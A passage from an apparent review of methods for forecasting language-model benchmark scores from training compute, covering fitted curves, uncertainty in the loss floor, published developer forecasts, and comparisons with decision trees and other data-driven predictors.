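Such a large search is practical because small runs take so little compute. If data grows in proportion to model size, a single run with 1 billion parameters takes as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million, or 65,536 runs with 4 million. A developer with a fixed compute budget may therefore get a better forecast from hundreds of well-tuned tiny models than from a few untuned medium-sized ones. The result comes from one dataset and one basic design, though, and a model with 268 million parameters is still very small.

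### Two routes to a task score

To forecast a model's ability, a forecaster can predict its loss from compute, then use a second curve to convert the loss into a task score. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta did this for Llama 3 by relating compute to the loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions, and then relating that loss to the share of questions answered correctly.

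In the direct route, the forecaster skips the loss and fits the score to compute. A straight line won't do, since it would eventually go above 100%. The usual choice is a logistic curve, which is S-shaped:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(p + q × log₁₀C))

C is training compute, and p and q are constants. The curve starts near 0%, rises fastest at 50%, and flattens as it approaches 100%.

On a multiple-choice test, the curve should start at the chance level instead of at zero, so Krajewski and colleagues rescale the score to (score − chance) / (1 − chance) before fitting. With four options per question, chance is 25%, and a score of 62.5% becomes 50%.

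Krajewski and colleagues prefer the direct method because the errors of the two steps compound. Their formula replaces the logistic curve with a power law for the logarithm of the score, −ln(score) = A/C^α, which can also give an S-shaped curve for the score. They fitted it to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The mean absolute error over twelve benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points, with errors from 0.5 on SciQ (science questions) to 5.6 on GSM8K (mathematics problems).

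Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, found little difference between loss and compute as predictors of benchmark scores. They fitted curves to saved copies of a 7-billion-parameter model from its first 80,000 training steps, then predicted its scores after 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far. The average error over ten benchmarks was 5.9 points using loss and 5.5 using compute. On HellaSwag, a common-sense test, both curves fitted the early scores well but missed the final score by 9 to 11 points. Predicting one model's later scores from its earlier ones isn't quite the same problem as predicting a larger model's scores from those of smaller models.

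The two-step route, which forecasts loss and then converts it to a score, is useful when small models score no better than chance, as they often do. Their scores then contain almost no information about progress, but their loss still falls steadily. The developer can also see afterwards whether the loss forecast or the conversion went wrong. Average errors don't capture these advantages. With either route, success varies a great deal from task to task.

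### A curve through the invented catalogue

A forecaster can fit a trend directly to the five-model catalogue from the nearest-neighbour example. The forecaster first converts each score into log-odds, ln(score / (1 − score)), because a logistic curve becomes a straight line on that scale.

| Log₁₀ of compute | Task score | Log-odds | Score on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23.00 | 32% | −0.75 | 32.7% |
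| 23.48 | 41% | −0.36 | 40.4% |
| 24.00 | 50% | 0.00 | 49.5% |
| 24.48 | 58% | 0.32 | 57.8% |
| 25.00 | 66% | 0.66 | 66.5% |

Ordinary least squares then gives the line

log-odds = −0.020 + 0.704 × (log₁₀C − 24)

For the run at 10²⁶ FLOP, which is beyond the range of the catalogue, the fitted log-odds are −0.020 + 0.704 × 2 = 1.388. Converting back gives 1 / (1 + e^−1.388), or about 80%, compared with 62% from averaging the two nearest models. For the run at 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is inside the range, the curve gives 55%, the same as the distance-weighted average of two neighbours.

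This example can't show which forecast is right, because the data are invented and there is no real model to check the forecasts against. The invented scores also rise more smoothly than real ones usually do, which makes the curve look better than it should.

The forecast of 80% also depends on choosing a logistic curve that runs from 0% to 100%. Other shapes are just as easy to justify. If a tenth of the questions had wrong or ambiguous answers, the highest achievable score might be 90%. If the test had four options per question, the curve should start at 25%.

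| Shape of the curve | Largest miss on the five models | Forecast at 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, from 0% to 100% | 0.7 points | 80% |
| Logistic, from 0% to 90% | 0.4 points | 77% |
| Logistic, from 25% to 100% | 2.8 points | 87% |
| Power law for the logarithm of the score | 0.2 points | 78% |

The four forecasts span ten points. The curve with a 25% floor fits worst, but a forecaster who knew the test was multiple-choice would have good reason to use it anyway. All four forecasts are far above 62%, so in this example whether to fit a curve matters more than which curve to fit.

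### How error grows with distance

For a straight-line fit, statisticians have an exact formula for how random scatter in the data affects the prediction. The variance of the predicted value at a point u* is

σ² × [ 1/n + (u* − ū)² / S ]

Here n is the number of runs, u is the logarithm of a run's compute, ū is the average of u over the runs, S is the sum of the runs' squared distances from ū, and σ is the scatter of individual runs around the line. The term 1/n comes from uncertainty about the height of the line. The other term comes from uncertainty about its slope. It grows with the square of the new run's distance from ū, because an error in the slope causes a larger forecast error the further the forecaster extends the line.

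In the catalogue, n = 5, ū = 23.99 and S = 2.50. The standard error is the square root of the variance, and it gives a typical size for the forecast error.

| Planned run (FLOP) | Standard error of the line |
|---|---|
| 2 × 10²⁴ | 0.49σ |
| 10²⁵ | 0.78σ |
| 10²⁶ | 1.35σ |
| 10²⁷ | 1.95σ |
| 10²⁸ | 2.57σ |

The forecast for the run at 10²⁶ FLOP has almost three times the standard error of the forecast for the run at 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Fitting the trend to more runs would reduce the error, and so would spreading those runs over a wider range of compute, which increases S.

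But the formula accounts only for scatter and assumes that the line has the right shape. In the catalogue, σ is 0.028 on the log-odds scale, so the standard error at 10²⁶ FLOP is about 0.6 percentage points. Changing the assumed floor or ceiling moved the forecast by three to seven points, so a published forecast of "80%, give or take 0.6" would leave out the larger source of error.

The same mathematics applies to loss if the irreducible loss E is known, because the logarithm of the loss above E then follows a straight line. Lourie and colleagues use it to calculate how much each small run influences the forecast. With four equally spaced sizes and a forecast one step beyond the largest, the forecast is a weighted sum of the four measurements, with weights of −½, 0, ½ and 1 from smallest to largest. An error in the largest run therefore shifts the forecast by the same amount, while an error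 in the second-smallest has no effect.

Because the smallest model has a negative weight, tuning it poorly makes the forecast too optimistic. If bad settings increase the gap between its measured loss and E by 2%, the fitted line becomes too steep and the forecast loss for the large model falls by about 1%. The same error in the largest of the small models raises the forecast by about 2%. Lourie and colleagues therefore suggest spending most of the compute on a few runs at the top of the range and doing many runs at the bottom, though they have not yet tried the full procedure.

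### The same data with a different floor

In practice, nobody knows E, so the forecaster has to estimate it together with the other constants. Small runs provide little information about E because their loss is still far above it. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) notes that this adds to the existing uncertainty from the slope.

Consider two invented loss curves that depend only on compute:

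Curve 1: L = 1.7 + 1.000 × (C/10²⁰)^−0.150

Curve 2: L = 1.5 + 1.195 × (C/10²⁰)^−0.1167

| Compute (FLOP) | Curve 1 (E = 1.7) | Curve 2 (E = 1.5) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 2.700 | 2.695 | 0.005 |
| 10²¹ | 2.408 | 2.413 | 0.005 |
| 10²² | 2.201 | 2.198 | 0.003 |
| 10²³ | 2.055 | 2.034 | 0.021 |
| 10²⁴ | 1.951 | 1.908 | 0.043 |
| 10²⁵ | 1.878 | 1.812 | 0.066 |

If the small runs cover 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP, the curves differ by at most about a quarter of a percent in that range, and ordinary noise could easily hide the difference. A lower floor and a slower decline have nearly the same effect there. At 10²⁵ FLOP, a thousand times the compute of the largest small run, the gap is more than ten times as wide. Reaching a loss of 1.878 on curve 2 takes about a fifth of the compute it takes on curve 1.

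Mlodozeniec and Frei found much larger differences. They constructed an artificial set of runs and two curves whose fitting errors were both within 1% of the minimum. At 300 times the compute range of the runs, the curves differed by a factor of 74.6 in the compute needed to reach a given loss. They then searched four real sets of runs for curves that fitted at least as well as the one from the standard procedure. The most optimistic and most pessimistic of these curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set.

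These factors make the uncertainty in a loss forecast look larger than it is, because on a nearly flat curve a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute. One of the four sets was Delphi, the source of Marin's accurate forecast, so an accurate forecast doesn't show that only one curve fit the small runs. Mlodozeniec and Frei recommend publishing the range of predictions from all curves that fit nearly equally well, which seems much more useful to a safety team than a single best fit.

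The problem also occurs outside language models. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted the same formula to models that classify jets of particles from physics experiments. The estimate of E could be anywhere from 0 to about 0.2 with almost no change in the fit, because a change in the data exponent compensated for it.

Lourie and colleagues fitted several scaling laws independently, each to a different sample of 128 runs at each of the four smallest model sizes. The laws agreed closely near the data, but their estimates of E varied widely, and their predictions diverged when extended to larger sizes. The researchers also compared two transformer designs that differ in where they place a layer that rescales the signal. One design did better at every size tested. The other appeared to overtake it at larger sizes when each design had its own E, but never did when both shared the same E. A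 developer's choice between the designs based on these curves would therefore depend on which assumption about E they made.

### When a small loss error becomes a large score error

In the two-step route, an error in the loss passes through the second curve, and the damage depends on how steep that curve is. Suppose a task score depends on loss as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(k × (L − 1.85)))

so that a model with a loss of 1.85 scores 50%. The constant k sets the steepness. Near the middle of the curve, an error of 0.01 in the loss changes the score by about 1 point if k = 4, and by about 5 points if k = 20.

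The two loss curves above predicted losses of 1.878 and 1.812 for a run at 10²⁵ FLOP. These correspond to scores of 47% and 54% with k = 4, and 36% and 68% with k = 20. If a company had to prepare stronger safeguards for any model above 50%, it would have to prepare them under the second curve but not the first, for either value of k, even though both curves fitted its small runs about equally well.

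How much this matters depends on how accurate the loss forecast is. A loss error of 0.2%, like the one in the Delphi forecast, would shift the score by about 2 points even on the steep curve. With the 5.17% error that Videau and colleagues found for the standard formula well beyond its range, a model that scores 50% could be forecast to score 87%.

A steep curve is also harder to estimate. With k = 20, a small model with a loss of 2.2 would score about 0.1%, and every smaller model would score lower. The developer could not fit the second curve until it had trained models large enough to reach the steep part of the curve. With k = 4, the small runs would score between 3% and 20%, which is enough to fit the curve. Small runs therefore often give the least warning on the tasks where forecast errors are most dangerous, although some apparent steepness comes from how a benchmark is scored.

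### When the training data changes

Predicting a model's score from its loss works only while the pretraining data stays the same, as the comparison of FineWeb-Edu and C4 models showed. Lourie and colleagues therefore limit their method to improving a model's design on a given dataset, and say that small experiments otherwise have limited power to predict what a large model will do.

Patel and colleagues show how weak the link between loss and score can be without that condition. They compared 18 reasoning models on six difficult benchmarks. The models came from six families that differed in both pretraining data and post-training. The models' loss on ordinary web text ranked them in an order that had an average rank correlation of only 0.36 with their benchmark scores, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship.

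A developer that keeps the same data mix for its next model can reuse its old curves. If it adds more code or a large amount of synthetic mathematics, it should train a new family of small models on the new mix and fit both steps again. Otherwise it might predict the new model's loss quite accurately and still be badly wrong about what the model can do.

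## How well fitted trends have predicted task scores

Most of the evidence about fitted trends comes from forward tests on models that already exist. Researchers fit the curve without the largest models' scores, but they have usually seen those scores and can try several formulas or drop awkward tasks before publishing. A developer that records a forecast before training can't adjust it this way. Published forecasts of that kind are much less common, and a developer that announces a forecast together with its result can choose to announce only the successful ones.

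### What developers forecast for their own models

The best-known forecast is for GPT-4. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company forecast the model's final loss on company code kept out of the training data. It fitted a curve to the losses of models trained with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the GPT-4 run started, without using partial results from it. On the published chart, GPT-4's final loss is almost exactly on the curve.

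OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's results on part of HumanEval, a test in which a model writes short Python functions, from models trained with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute. It registered these forecasts before training finished, using only information from before training began. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, because small models almost never solve them and so provide too few successes to fit a trend. It sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. OpenAI's report charts only the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. OpenAI writes that the forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

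OpenAI forecast the average logarithm of the pass rate over the problems in a group, which is not quite a task score because averaging the pass rates themselves gives a different answer. If a model solves one problem on every attempt and another on 1% of attempts, its average pass rate is 50.5%, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 10%. OpenAI published no forecast of GPT-4's score on the whole of HumanEval, which was 67.0%.

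Outsiders can't calculate how far off the forecasts were, because the report shows them only as curves and points on charts. The charts express compute as a fraction of GPT-4's, which OpenAI kept secret. The forecasts are good evidence that a developer can predict loss and some coding ability across a gap of three or four orders of magnitude in compute. They don't cover the many other tests in the same report, and OpenAI acknowledged that some capabilities were still hard to predict. It planned to register forecasts for a range of capabilities before future large runs, and hoped other developers would do the same.

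In 2024, Meta published a similar forecast of how its largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, would score on ARC Challenge, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. The small runs behind the forecast used up to 10²² FLOP, and the large model used 3.8 × 10²⁵, or 3,800 times as much. Meta predicted loss from compute and then score from loss, fitting the second curve to the small runs and the older Llama 2 models. It reported that the forecast was only slightly too low.

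The test was easier than such a long extrapolation suggests, because the large model answered well over 90% of the questions correctly. Near the top of an S-shaped curve, even a considerable error in the predicted loss barely changes the predicted score. A benchmark on which the model scored 50% would have been a much harder test.

Readers also don't know how many other forecasts these companies made. If one forecast in four is within two points of the result, a developer that makes ten independent forecasts has a 94% chance of at least one success to publish. There is no evidence that OpenAI or Meta selected forecasts this way, but only a public list of forecasts from before the run would rule it out.

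After its accurate loss forecast for Delphi, Marin registered another in advance for a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active for any one token. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) gives the registered loss as 2.252, and the run finished with a lower one. The developer will welcome this result, but a safety team should count it as an error in the more dangerous direction, because the model turned out better than forecast.

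Marin also forecast Delphi's scores on MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K. Its models trained with less than about 10²¹ FLOP score near chance on these tests, so it used the two-step route and fitted the second curve to models from outside the family. That curve may not hold for Delphi, because those models were trained on different data.

### Averages, single tasks and distance

In early tests on existing models, averages over many tasks were much easier to forecast than single tasks. David Owen of Epoch AI reported in 2024 on eleven kinds of language model that covered five orders of magnitude in compute. When he extrapolated by one order of magnitude, the mean absolute error was 6 percentage points for the combined score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks, and 18 points for individual BIG-Bench tasks. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel in an average, but this doesn't help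 a safety team that wants to forecast one ability, such as finding security flaws in software.

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, also forecast an average. They predicted the loss of two models from experiments that used 300 times less compute, but predicted the average share of wrong answers from experiments that used only 20 times less.

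Forecasts for single tasks can be much more accurate than Owen's when all the models share a recipe. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (*Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, 2024) trained a "ladder" of small models to forecast the scores of two larger ones, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion. The ladder took about 1% of the compute of the target models. With the two-step method, the forecasts for four multiple-choice tasks were within 2 points for both targets. The average error on four other tasks was 6.9 points, and these were often tasks whose scores fluctuated more from one saved copy of a model to the next. A developer can measure this fluctuation on small models before relying on a forecast.

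In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) tested how far ahead such forecasts work, using Pythia, a family of eight models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They fitted a formula based on OpenAI's to all saved copies of the models below some compute limit, predicted the largest model's GSM8K result, then raised the limit and repeated the test. The forecasts became reliable only when the limit was within a factor of about 100 of the largest model's compute. At lower limits, the errors were larger and the fitted constants were unstable.

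Even the reliable forecasts had an error of about 10% in the negative logarithm of the pass rate. If a model scores 80%, an error of that size puts the forecast between 78% and 82%. If a model scores 5%, the forecast could be anywhere from 3.7% to 6.7%. That range is only 3 percentage points wide, but the highest forecast is nearly twice the lowest.

OpenAI's forecast covered a gap ten times as wide, but under conditions that made prediction easier. The company had designed its training methods to behave predictably at different model sizes, and it fitted its formula only to problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once. Schaeffer and colleagues used a random sample of 128 problems and the Pythia models, which their developers had not built for this purpose.

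### The disagreement over individual tasks

Two papers from 2025 used quite different methods and reached apparently opposite conclusions about predicting scores on single tasks. In July, *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho) reported that scores followed a simple trend in only 39% of cases. In December, Krajewski and colleagues reported that a simple law based on training compute predicts scores well.

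| | Lourie, Hu and Cho | Krajewski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Existing models from Gadre and colleagues, 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters | 130 new training runs, up to 17 billion parameters |
| Training data | Several text collections | One fixed mix of web text, code and mathematics, plus a check on C4 |
| Tasks | 46 | 12 |
| Input to the curve | Loss on a chosen text | Training compute |
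| Test | Do the scores lie close to a straight line after a transformation of the loss? | How far does the curve miss on runs with up to 6.7 times more compute? |
| Result | 18 tasks passed | Average miss of 2.0 points |

Lourie, Hu and Cho sorted the 28 tasks where fitted trends failed by the type of failure. On some, larger models did worse, or did better and then worse. On others, the scores were very noisy, showed no trend, or jumped suddenly. The tasks came from well-known collections, so the researchers argue that irregular behaviour is common and easy to find.

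They also showed that the choice of text for measuring loss can reverse a conclusion. On CoQA, a test of answering questions about a passage in conversation, they compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, another large text collection. The RedPajama models reached good scores sooner as loss fell when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models did when it was measured on computer code. This is probably because RedPajama contains much more code than C4, which lowers a model's loss on code without making it much better at conversation. A developer using such a curve to choose training data could therefore pick either collection, depending on which text it used to measure loss, and no choice of text is obviously right.

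Lourie, Hu and Cho then looked at ten tasks that appear in two separate studies, and found that three had different trends in each. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in the other, which used more answer options per question. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend in one study but none in the other, whose models covered too narrow a range of loss. Both cases suggest that some of the irregularity comes from how people set up the test. The researchers accept that better methods might remove it, and limit their conclusion to current practice.

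Krajewski and colleagues avoided several of these problems. They used one data mix and one recipe for all their main runs, and they predicted scores from compute, so they didn't have to choose a text for measuring loss. They also fitted the curve only to runs that scored at least five points above chance. A developer planning its next model can do all of this, so their result is closer to what a developer could achieve. An outsider comparing models from different laboratories works under conditions closer to those that Lourie, Hu and Cho studied.

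Whether a task has a usable trend depends on the training data. When Krajewski and colleagues repeated their experiments on C4 alone, only eight of the twelve benchmarks rose more than ten points above chance, so the other four no longer had a usable trend. The models did no better than chance on code and mathematics, because C4 has little of either.

The teams also defined success differently. Lourie, Hu and Cho count a sudden jump in scores as irregular, even if an S-shaped curve would fit it. They also count a task with no trend as irregular, although a forecaster could predict it quite accurately by guessing that the next model will score the same as the last. When scores are low, a small average error can make a forecast look better than it is. On LBPP, a difficult coding benchmark, Krajewski and colleagues missed by only 1.5 points, but the score was only about 11%, so the relative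 error was 13%.

The short range of extrapolation is probably the most important limit on the optimistic result. The largest models had at most 6.7 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. At the fivefold yearly growth given in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute of record training runs grows by that factor in about 14 months. The result supports forecasting the next model from a recent predecessor, but not from a set of small runs with a thousandth of the compute. Krajewski and colleagues themselves say that extrapolation becomes reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differs from task to task.

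Their comparison of formulas also shows that a close fit to smaller runs is weak evidence that a formula will predict larger ones. A formula that allows the trend to bend at one point fitted the smaller runs better than the simple law, with a typical miss of 0.7 points against 1.1, but its average miss on the larger runs was 2.0 points against 1.5. In the same comparison, two versions of the two-step method missed by 4.4 and 4.7 points. The choice between one step and two remains unsettled, because Bhagia and colleagues got within 2 points on half their tasks with two steps, and Patel and colleagues found little difference.

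### Small errors on scores that hardly move

All three critics from July 2025 later joined a larger study, *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which fitted logistic curves from loss to score on 66 tasks. The study used each model's actual loss to predict its score, so any error came from converting loss to a score. The average error was 3.6 points. It was about four times as high on models from other families as on runs that differed from the fitted ones only in their random seed.

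On some tests, the fitted curves were barely more accurate than always guessing the average score of the earlier models. The curves missed by 3.6 points on MMLU and 6.5 on BoolQ, while guessing the average missed by 3.9 and 7.0. Most of these models were small, and their scores on such tests hardly varied, so the curves could be fairly accurate while barely improving on that guess. The improvement was larger on HellaSwag, where the curves missed by 4.0 points and guessing the average missed by 6.6.

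Hu and colleagues also trained a small neural network on 144 past training runs to forecast scores. Its inputs are the probabilities a model gives to individual words and the model's scores so far, and it doesn't assume a particular formula. The network cut the average error to 2.0 points. But it needs data from the first 20% of a run, so a developer can use it to decide whether to continue training but not whether to start.

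*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces a further problem with multiple-choice tests to the probability that a model places on wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 30%. It answers correctly if the three wrong options get 25%, 25% and 20%, but incorrectly if one of them gets 45%. The loss on the correct answer is the same in both cases, so even a perfect forecast of that loss doesn't determine the score.

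### Replacing loss with a measure closer to the task

Patel and colleagues tried to find a better input than loss on general text. They gave a model a problem with an expert's written solution and measured how well it predicted each token of the solution. A model that can't solve a problem may still predict the right next step when given the steps before it. The researchers took ten measurements at each token, such as whether the expert's token was among the model's five most likely choices. They averaged each measurement in eight ways, producing 80 candidate measures. Some of the averages gave more weight to rare tokens or to places where the model's predictions were less certain.

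They tested these measures on the 7-billion-parameter model whose final scores they had also forecast from loss and compute. For each benchmark, they chose the measure that had extrapolated best within the early part of training. The average error over ten benchmarks was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 when forecasting from loss and 5.5 when forecasting from compute.

The improvement was uneven, however. The new measure gave the best forecast on only five of the ten benchmarks:

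| Benchmark | Error with the new measure | Error with loss | Error with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.3 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| MMLU | 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.4 | 2.3 | 12.9 |
| ARC Easy | 4.9 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 6.9 | 8.6 | 0.0 |

A developer interested in one benchmark can't know in advance which column will be best. Patel and colleagues also made these forecasts about 6% of the way through a single training run. A forecast before training would require the measures to follow a predictable curve from small models to larger ones, which they have not tested.

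The evidence is stronger for ranking. Patel and colleagues used models with as few as 4 million parameters to compare 25 training datasets for a 1-billion-parameter model. Using one measure, they ordered more than 85% of dataset pairs correctly with about 1/100,000 of the larger model's compute. They needed roughly 10,000 times as much compute to rank the datasets equally well by the small models' benchmark scores.

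Schaeffer and colleagues had earlier tried a simpler measure, the probability that a model assigns to a complete reference solution. The constants in their formula stayed nearly the same even when the largest model in the fit used 100,000 times less compute than the target. But the forecasts were about as accurate as those based on compute, so stable constants don't guarantee a better forecast.

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, instead make the benchmark easier. They show the model part of a worked solution, for example the first half, or all of it with some words hidden. Small models that normally score near zero then begin to get answers right. The researchers vary the amount of help, fit one formula to scores at all levels of help and all model sizes, and use it to predict a larger model's score with no help.

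A new forecasting method was tested on the Delphi models, the largest of which scored 25.9% on GSM8K. An ordinary curve fitted to models with up to a tenth of that model's compute predicted about 14%. The score was much harder to predict than the loss, which had been forecast to within 0.2% for the same model. With hints from a stronger model that could see the solution, the new method came within 3 points of the actual score using models with at most a thousandth of the compute.

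Across several model families and three difficult benchmarks, the median error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 without. In the worst case, an ordinary curve fitted to the scores of two small Qwen2.5 models predicted nearly 100% on a mathematics competition for a model that scored 12%. However, the main comparison excludes cases in which every model in a family already scored above zero, which give ordinary curves the most information. The researchers also designed and tested the method on models whose scores they could already measure.

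Prediction accuracy on Delphi depended on training several copies of most of the models with different random seeds and averaging their scores. The average error over nine sets of small models was 3.3 points with this averaging and 10.2 points with only the original copy at each compute level.

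## Tests of both methods on the same models

The fairest test would hold out the strongest models from a set of finished ones, then forecast their scores both by averaging the scores of similar weaker models and by extending a curve fitted to the weaker models. No published study seems to have done this with plain nearest-neighbour matching on attributes that a developer knows before training. The comparison of compute bins with an S-shaped curve came close, but it tested only new models within the compute range of the old ones.

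Other studies do average the results of nearest neighbours, but their measures of similarity don't help before training. *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (2026) matches models by their trained weights, which a planned model doesn't have. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) matches models by their scores on other benchmarks, which requires testing the new model first. A baseline in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* matches tests by their descriptions instead of matching models. The best evidence therefore comes from methods that learn from past models less directly, such as decision trees.

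### Decision trees against a straight line

Liu and colleagues came closest to the missing test. They predicted the scores of their 92 open models from each model's size, training data and architecture, without using its scores on other benchmarks. The models had between 11 million and 110 billion parameters, came out between 2019 and 2024, and had no post-training. The researchers compared four methods, with these mean absolute errors in percentage points:

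| Method | Inputs | GSM8K | HumanEval | Average of nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of past models | None | 15.65 | 11.79 | 12.0 |
| Straight line on a log scale | Parameters and tokens | 11.03 | 8.61 | 7.0 |
| Decision trees, scale only | Parameters and tokens | 6.04 | 8.08 | 5.2 |
| Decision trees, all features | Also architecture and data | 5.10 | 6.93 | 4.3 |

The last column covers eight benchmarks, with MMLU counted twice because the researchers ran it in two formats.

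In the main result, the extra features cut the error by 3% to 28% compared with scale alone. But the scale-only method, which Liu and colleagues call "scaling laws", also uses decision trees, so this result measures how much the extra features help and is little evidence of whether past models predict better than a formula. Comparing the straight line with the scale-only trees is a better test of that, because both use the same two inputs. The trees' error was 45% lower than the line's on GSM8K, but only 6% lower on HumanEval and 1% lower on Lambada, a test of guessing the last word of a passage.

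The straight line was also a weak baseline. Many small models score close to zero on GSM8K, and scores climb quickly among larger ones, so a straight line fits them badly. An S-shaped curve might have done much better, but the comparison didn't include one. The trees clearly beat a straight line within the range of past models, but they may not beat the curves that forecasters normally use.

The extra features helped most on Lambada and least on a mathematics test. The share of code in the training data was one of the most useful features. Models with more than about 20% to 25% code tended to do better on HumanEval and worse on language tests. A forecaster predicting coding ability from comparable models should probably choose models whose share of code is close to the new model's.

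A developer might gain less from the extra features than the table suggests. Many companies don't publish their data mix, so Liu and colleagues estimated it from the finished models. They had each model generate 5,000 to 10,000 texts from an empty prompt, then used another language model to sort the texts into categories such as web pages, books and code. A developer can't do this with a model that hasn't been trained, but does know the real data mix, and the estimated share of web text correlated closely with the documented share (0.92). Estimates of writing style, such as sentence length, were less reliable.

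The researchers also chose the features one at a time, each time adding the one that reduced the error most. They apparently did this on the same 92 models as the final comparison. With so many candidate features and so few models, some of the chosen features probably reduced the error by chance.

Liu and colleagues checked some of their findings on new training runs. The trees suggested that about 8% code is best for language tasks, that 15% to 25% is a good compromise if coding also matters, and that more web text makes a model less truthful. They then trained models with 460 million parameters on different data mixes. The results mostly agreed with these findings, although a model trained on 50% web text did slightly better on one measure of truthfulness than a model trained on 30%. This is good evidence that a catalogue of past models can help a developer choose between data mixes, but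 it isn't a test of forecasts of the scores themselves.

### What random folds leave untested

Liu and colleagues measured the errors with three-fold cross-validation. They split the 92 models at random into three groups, trained the trees on two groups, predicted the third, and rotated until they had predicted every model once. They repeated this with 50 random seeds so that the averages don't depend on a single split.

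A random split is still not a forward test, even when repeated. If one model from a family of three is in the test group, there is about an 89% chance that at least one of its siblings is in the training groups, so the trees could usually learn from a model with nearly the same data and recipe. They could also use a model from 2024 to predict one from 2020.

The trees have the same edge bias as an average of neighbours when forecasting a model larger than any past one. A decision tree sorts models by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a model has more than 30 billion parameters, and gives the same forecast to all models with the same answers. Liu and colleagues added up the outputs of many small trees, but each tree has a highest size threshold, above which a larger model gets no higher forecast. A tree that fitted the invented five-model catalogue perfectly would forecast 66%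 for runs at 10²⁵, 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ FLOP.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge this, saying their method suits models with roughly 10 million to 100 billion parameters and 50 billion to 3 trillion training tokens. They leave better extrapolation to future work. Developers had already exceeded that range by the time the study came out. Meta trained Llama 3 8B, a fairly small model from 2024, on 15 trillion tokens.

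The averages in the table would barely show it if a method failed on the largest models. Suppose the trees missed the three largest models by 20 points each and the other 89 by 4.5 points each. The mean absolute error would be only 5.0 points, but a developer planning a training run larger than any before it should expect an error closer to 20.

### A test beyond the range of past runs

Zhang, Wen and Ma (2026), in *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz*, tested how well trees and a fitted formula predict pretraining loss, rather than task scores. Their data came from two open projects, Marin and StepLaw, with more than 5,000 training runs that deliberately covered many settings, including bad ones. They trained all methods on runs with up to 430 million parameters, then tested them on other runs in that range and on larger ones, with up to 1.2 billion parameters and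 ten times the compute.

The formula was the standard one, which predicts loss from parameters and tokens. The trees also used the learning rate, batch size and other settings. The table gives the mean absolute error in predicted loss.

| Method | Marin, inside the range | Marin, larger models | StepLaw, inside the range | StepLaw, larger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | 0.0188 | 0.0325 | 0.0095 | 0.0246 |
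| Fitted formula | 0.0566 | 0.0240 | 0.0704 | 0.0440 |
| Formula plus learned correction | 0.0109 | 0.0168 | 0.0097 | 0.0223 |

Inside the range, the trees were far more accurate than the formula. On larger models, the trees' error rose by 73% in the Marin data, making them less accurate than the formula. Their error rose by 160% in the StepLaw data, but they were still more accurate than the formula.

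These results make the formula look worse than it would be for a careful developer. The researchers fitted it to the best run at each combination of size and data, and it makes the same prediction whether the learning rate is good or terrible. Much of its error therefore comes from runs that were badly tuned on purpose. Failing to account for bad settings matters less when predicting an expensive run, because the developer will try hard to avoid them.

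The method in the last row combines the two approaches. Zhang, Wen and Ma first fit the formula, then train a small language model to read a run's full list of settings and predict how far the run's loss will be from the formula's forecast. The formula extends the trend to larger models, while the past runs show how much a particular choice of settings helps or hurts. The combination forecast larger models more accurately than both of the other methods in both datasets. Training the language model to predict the correction also gave better forecasts for larger models than training it to predict the loss directly, which suggests that the formula helps even though its own forecasts are crude.

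A factor of ten in compute is a short extrapolation, and 1.2 billion parameters is small. The runs also used only two pretraining datasets. Zhang, Wen and Ma don't expect their method to work on an entirely new dataset or architecture without further training runs, and they didn't test whether better loss forecasts lead to better forecasts of task scores.

### Filling in a table of scores

A forecaster can also learn from past models by arranging their scores in a table, with a row for each model and a column for each task. Most such tables have many gaps. Companies like Netflix have the same problem with film ratings, and a common solution is matrix factorisation. This method assigns a short list of numbers to each row and each column. It predicts a score by multiplying each number in the row's list by the matching number in the column's list, then adding up the results.

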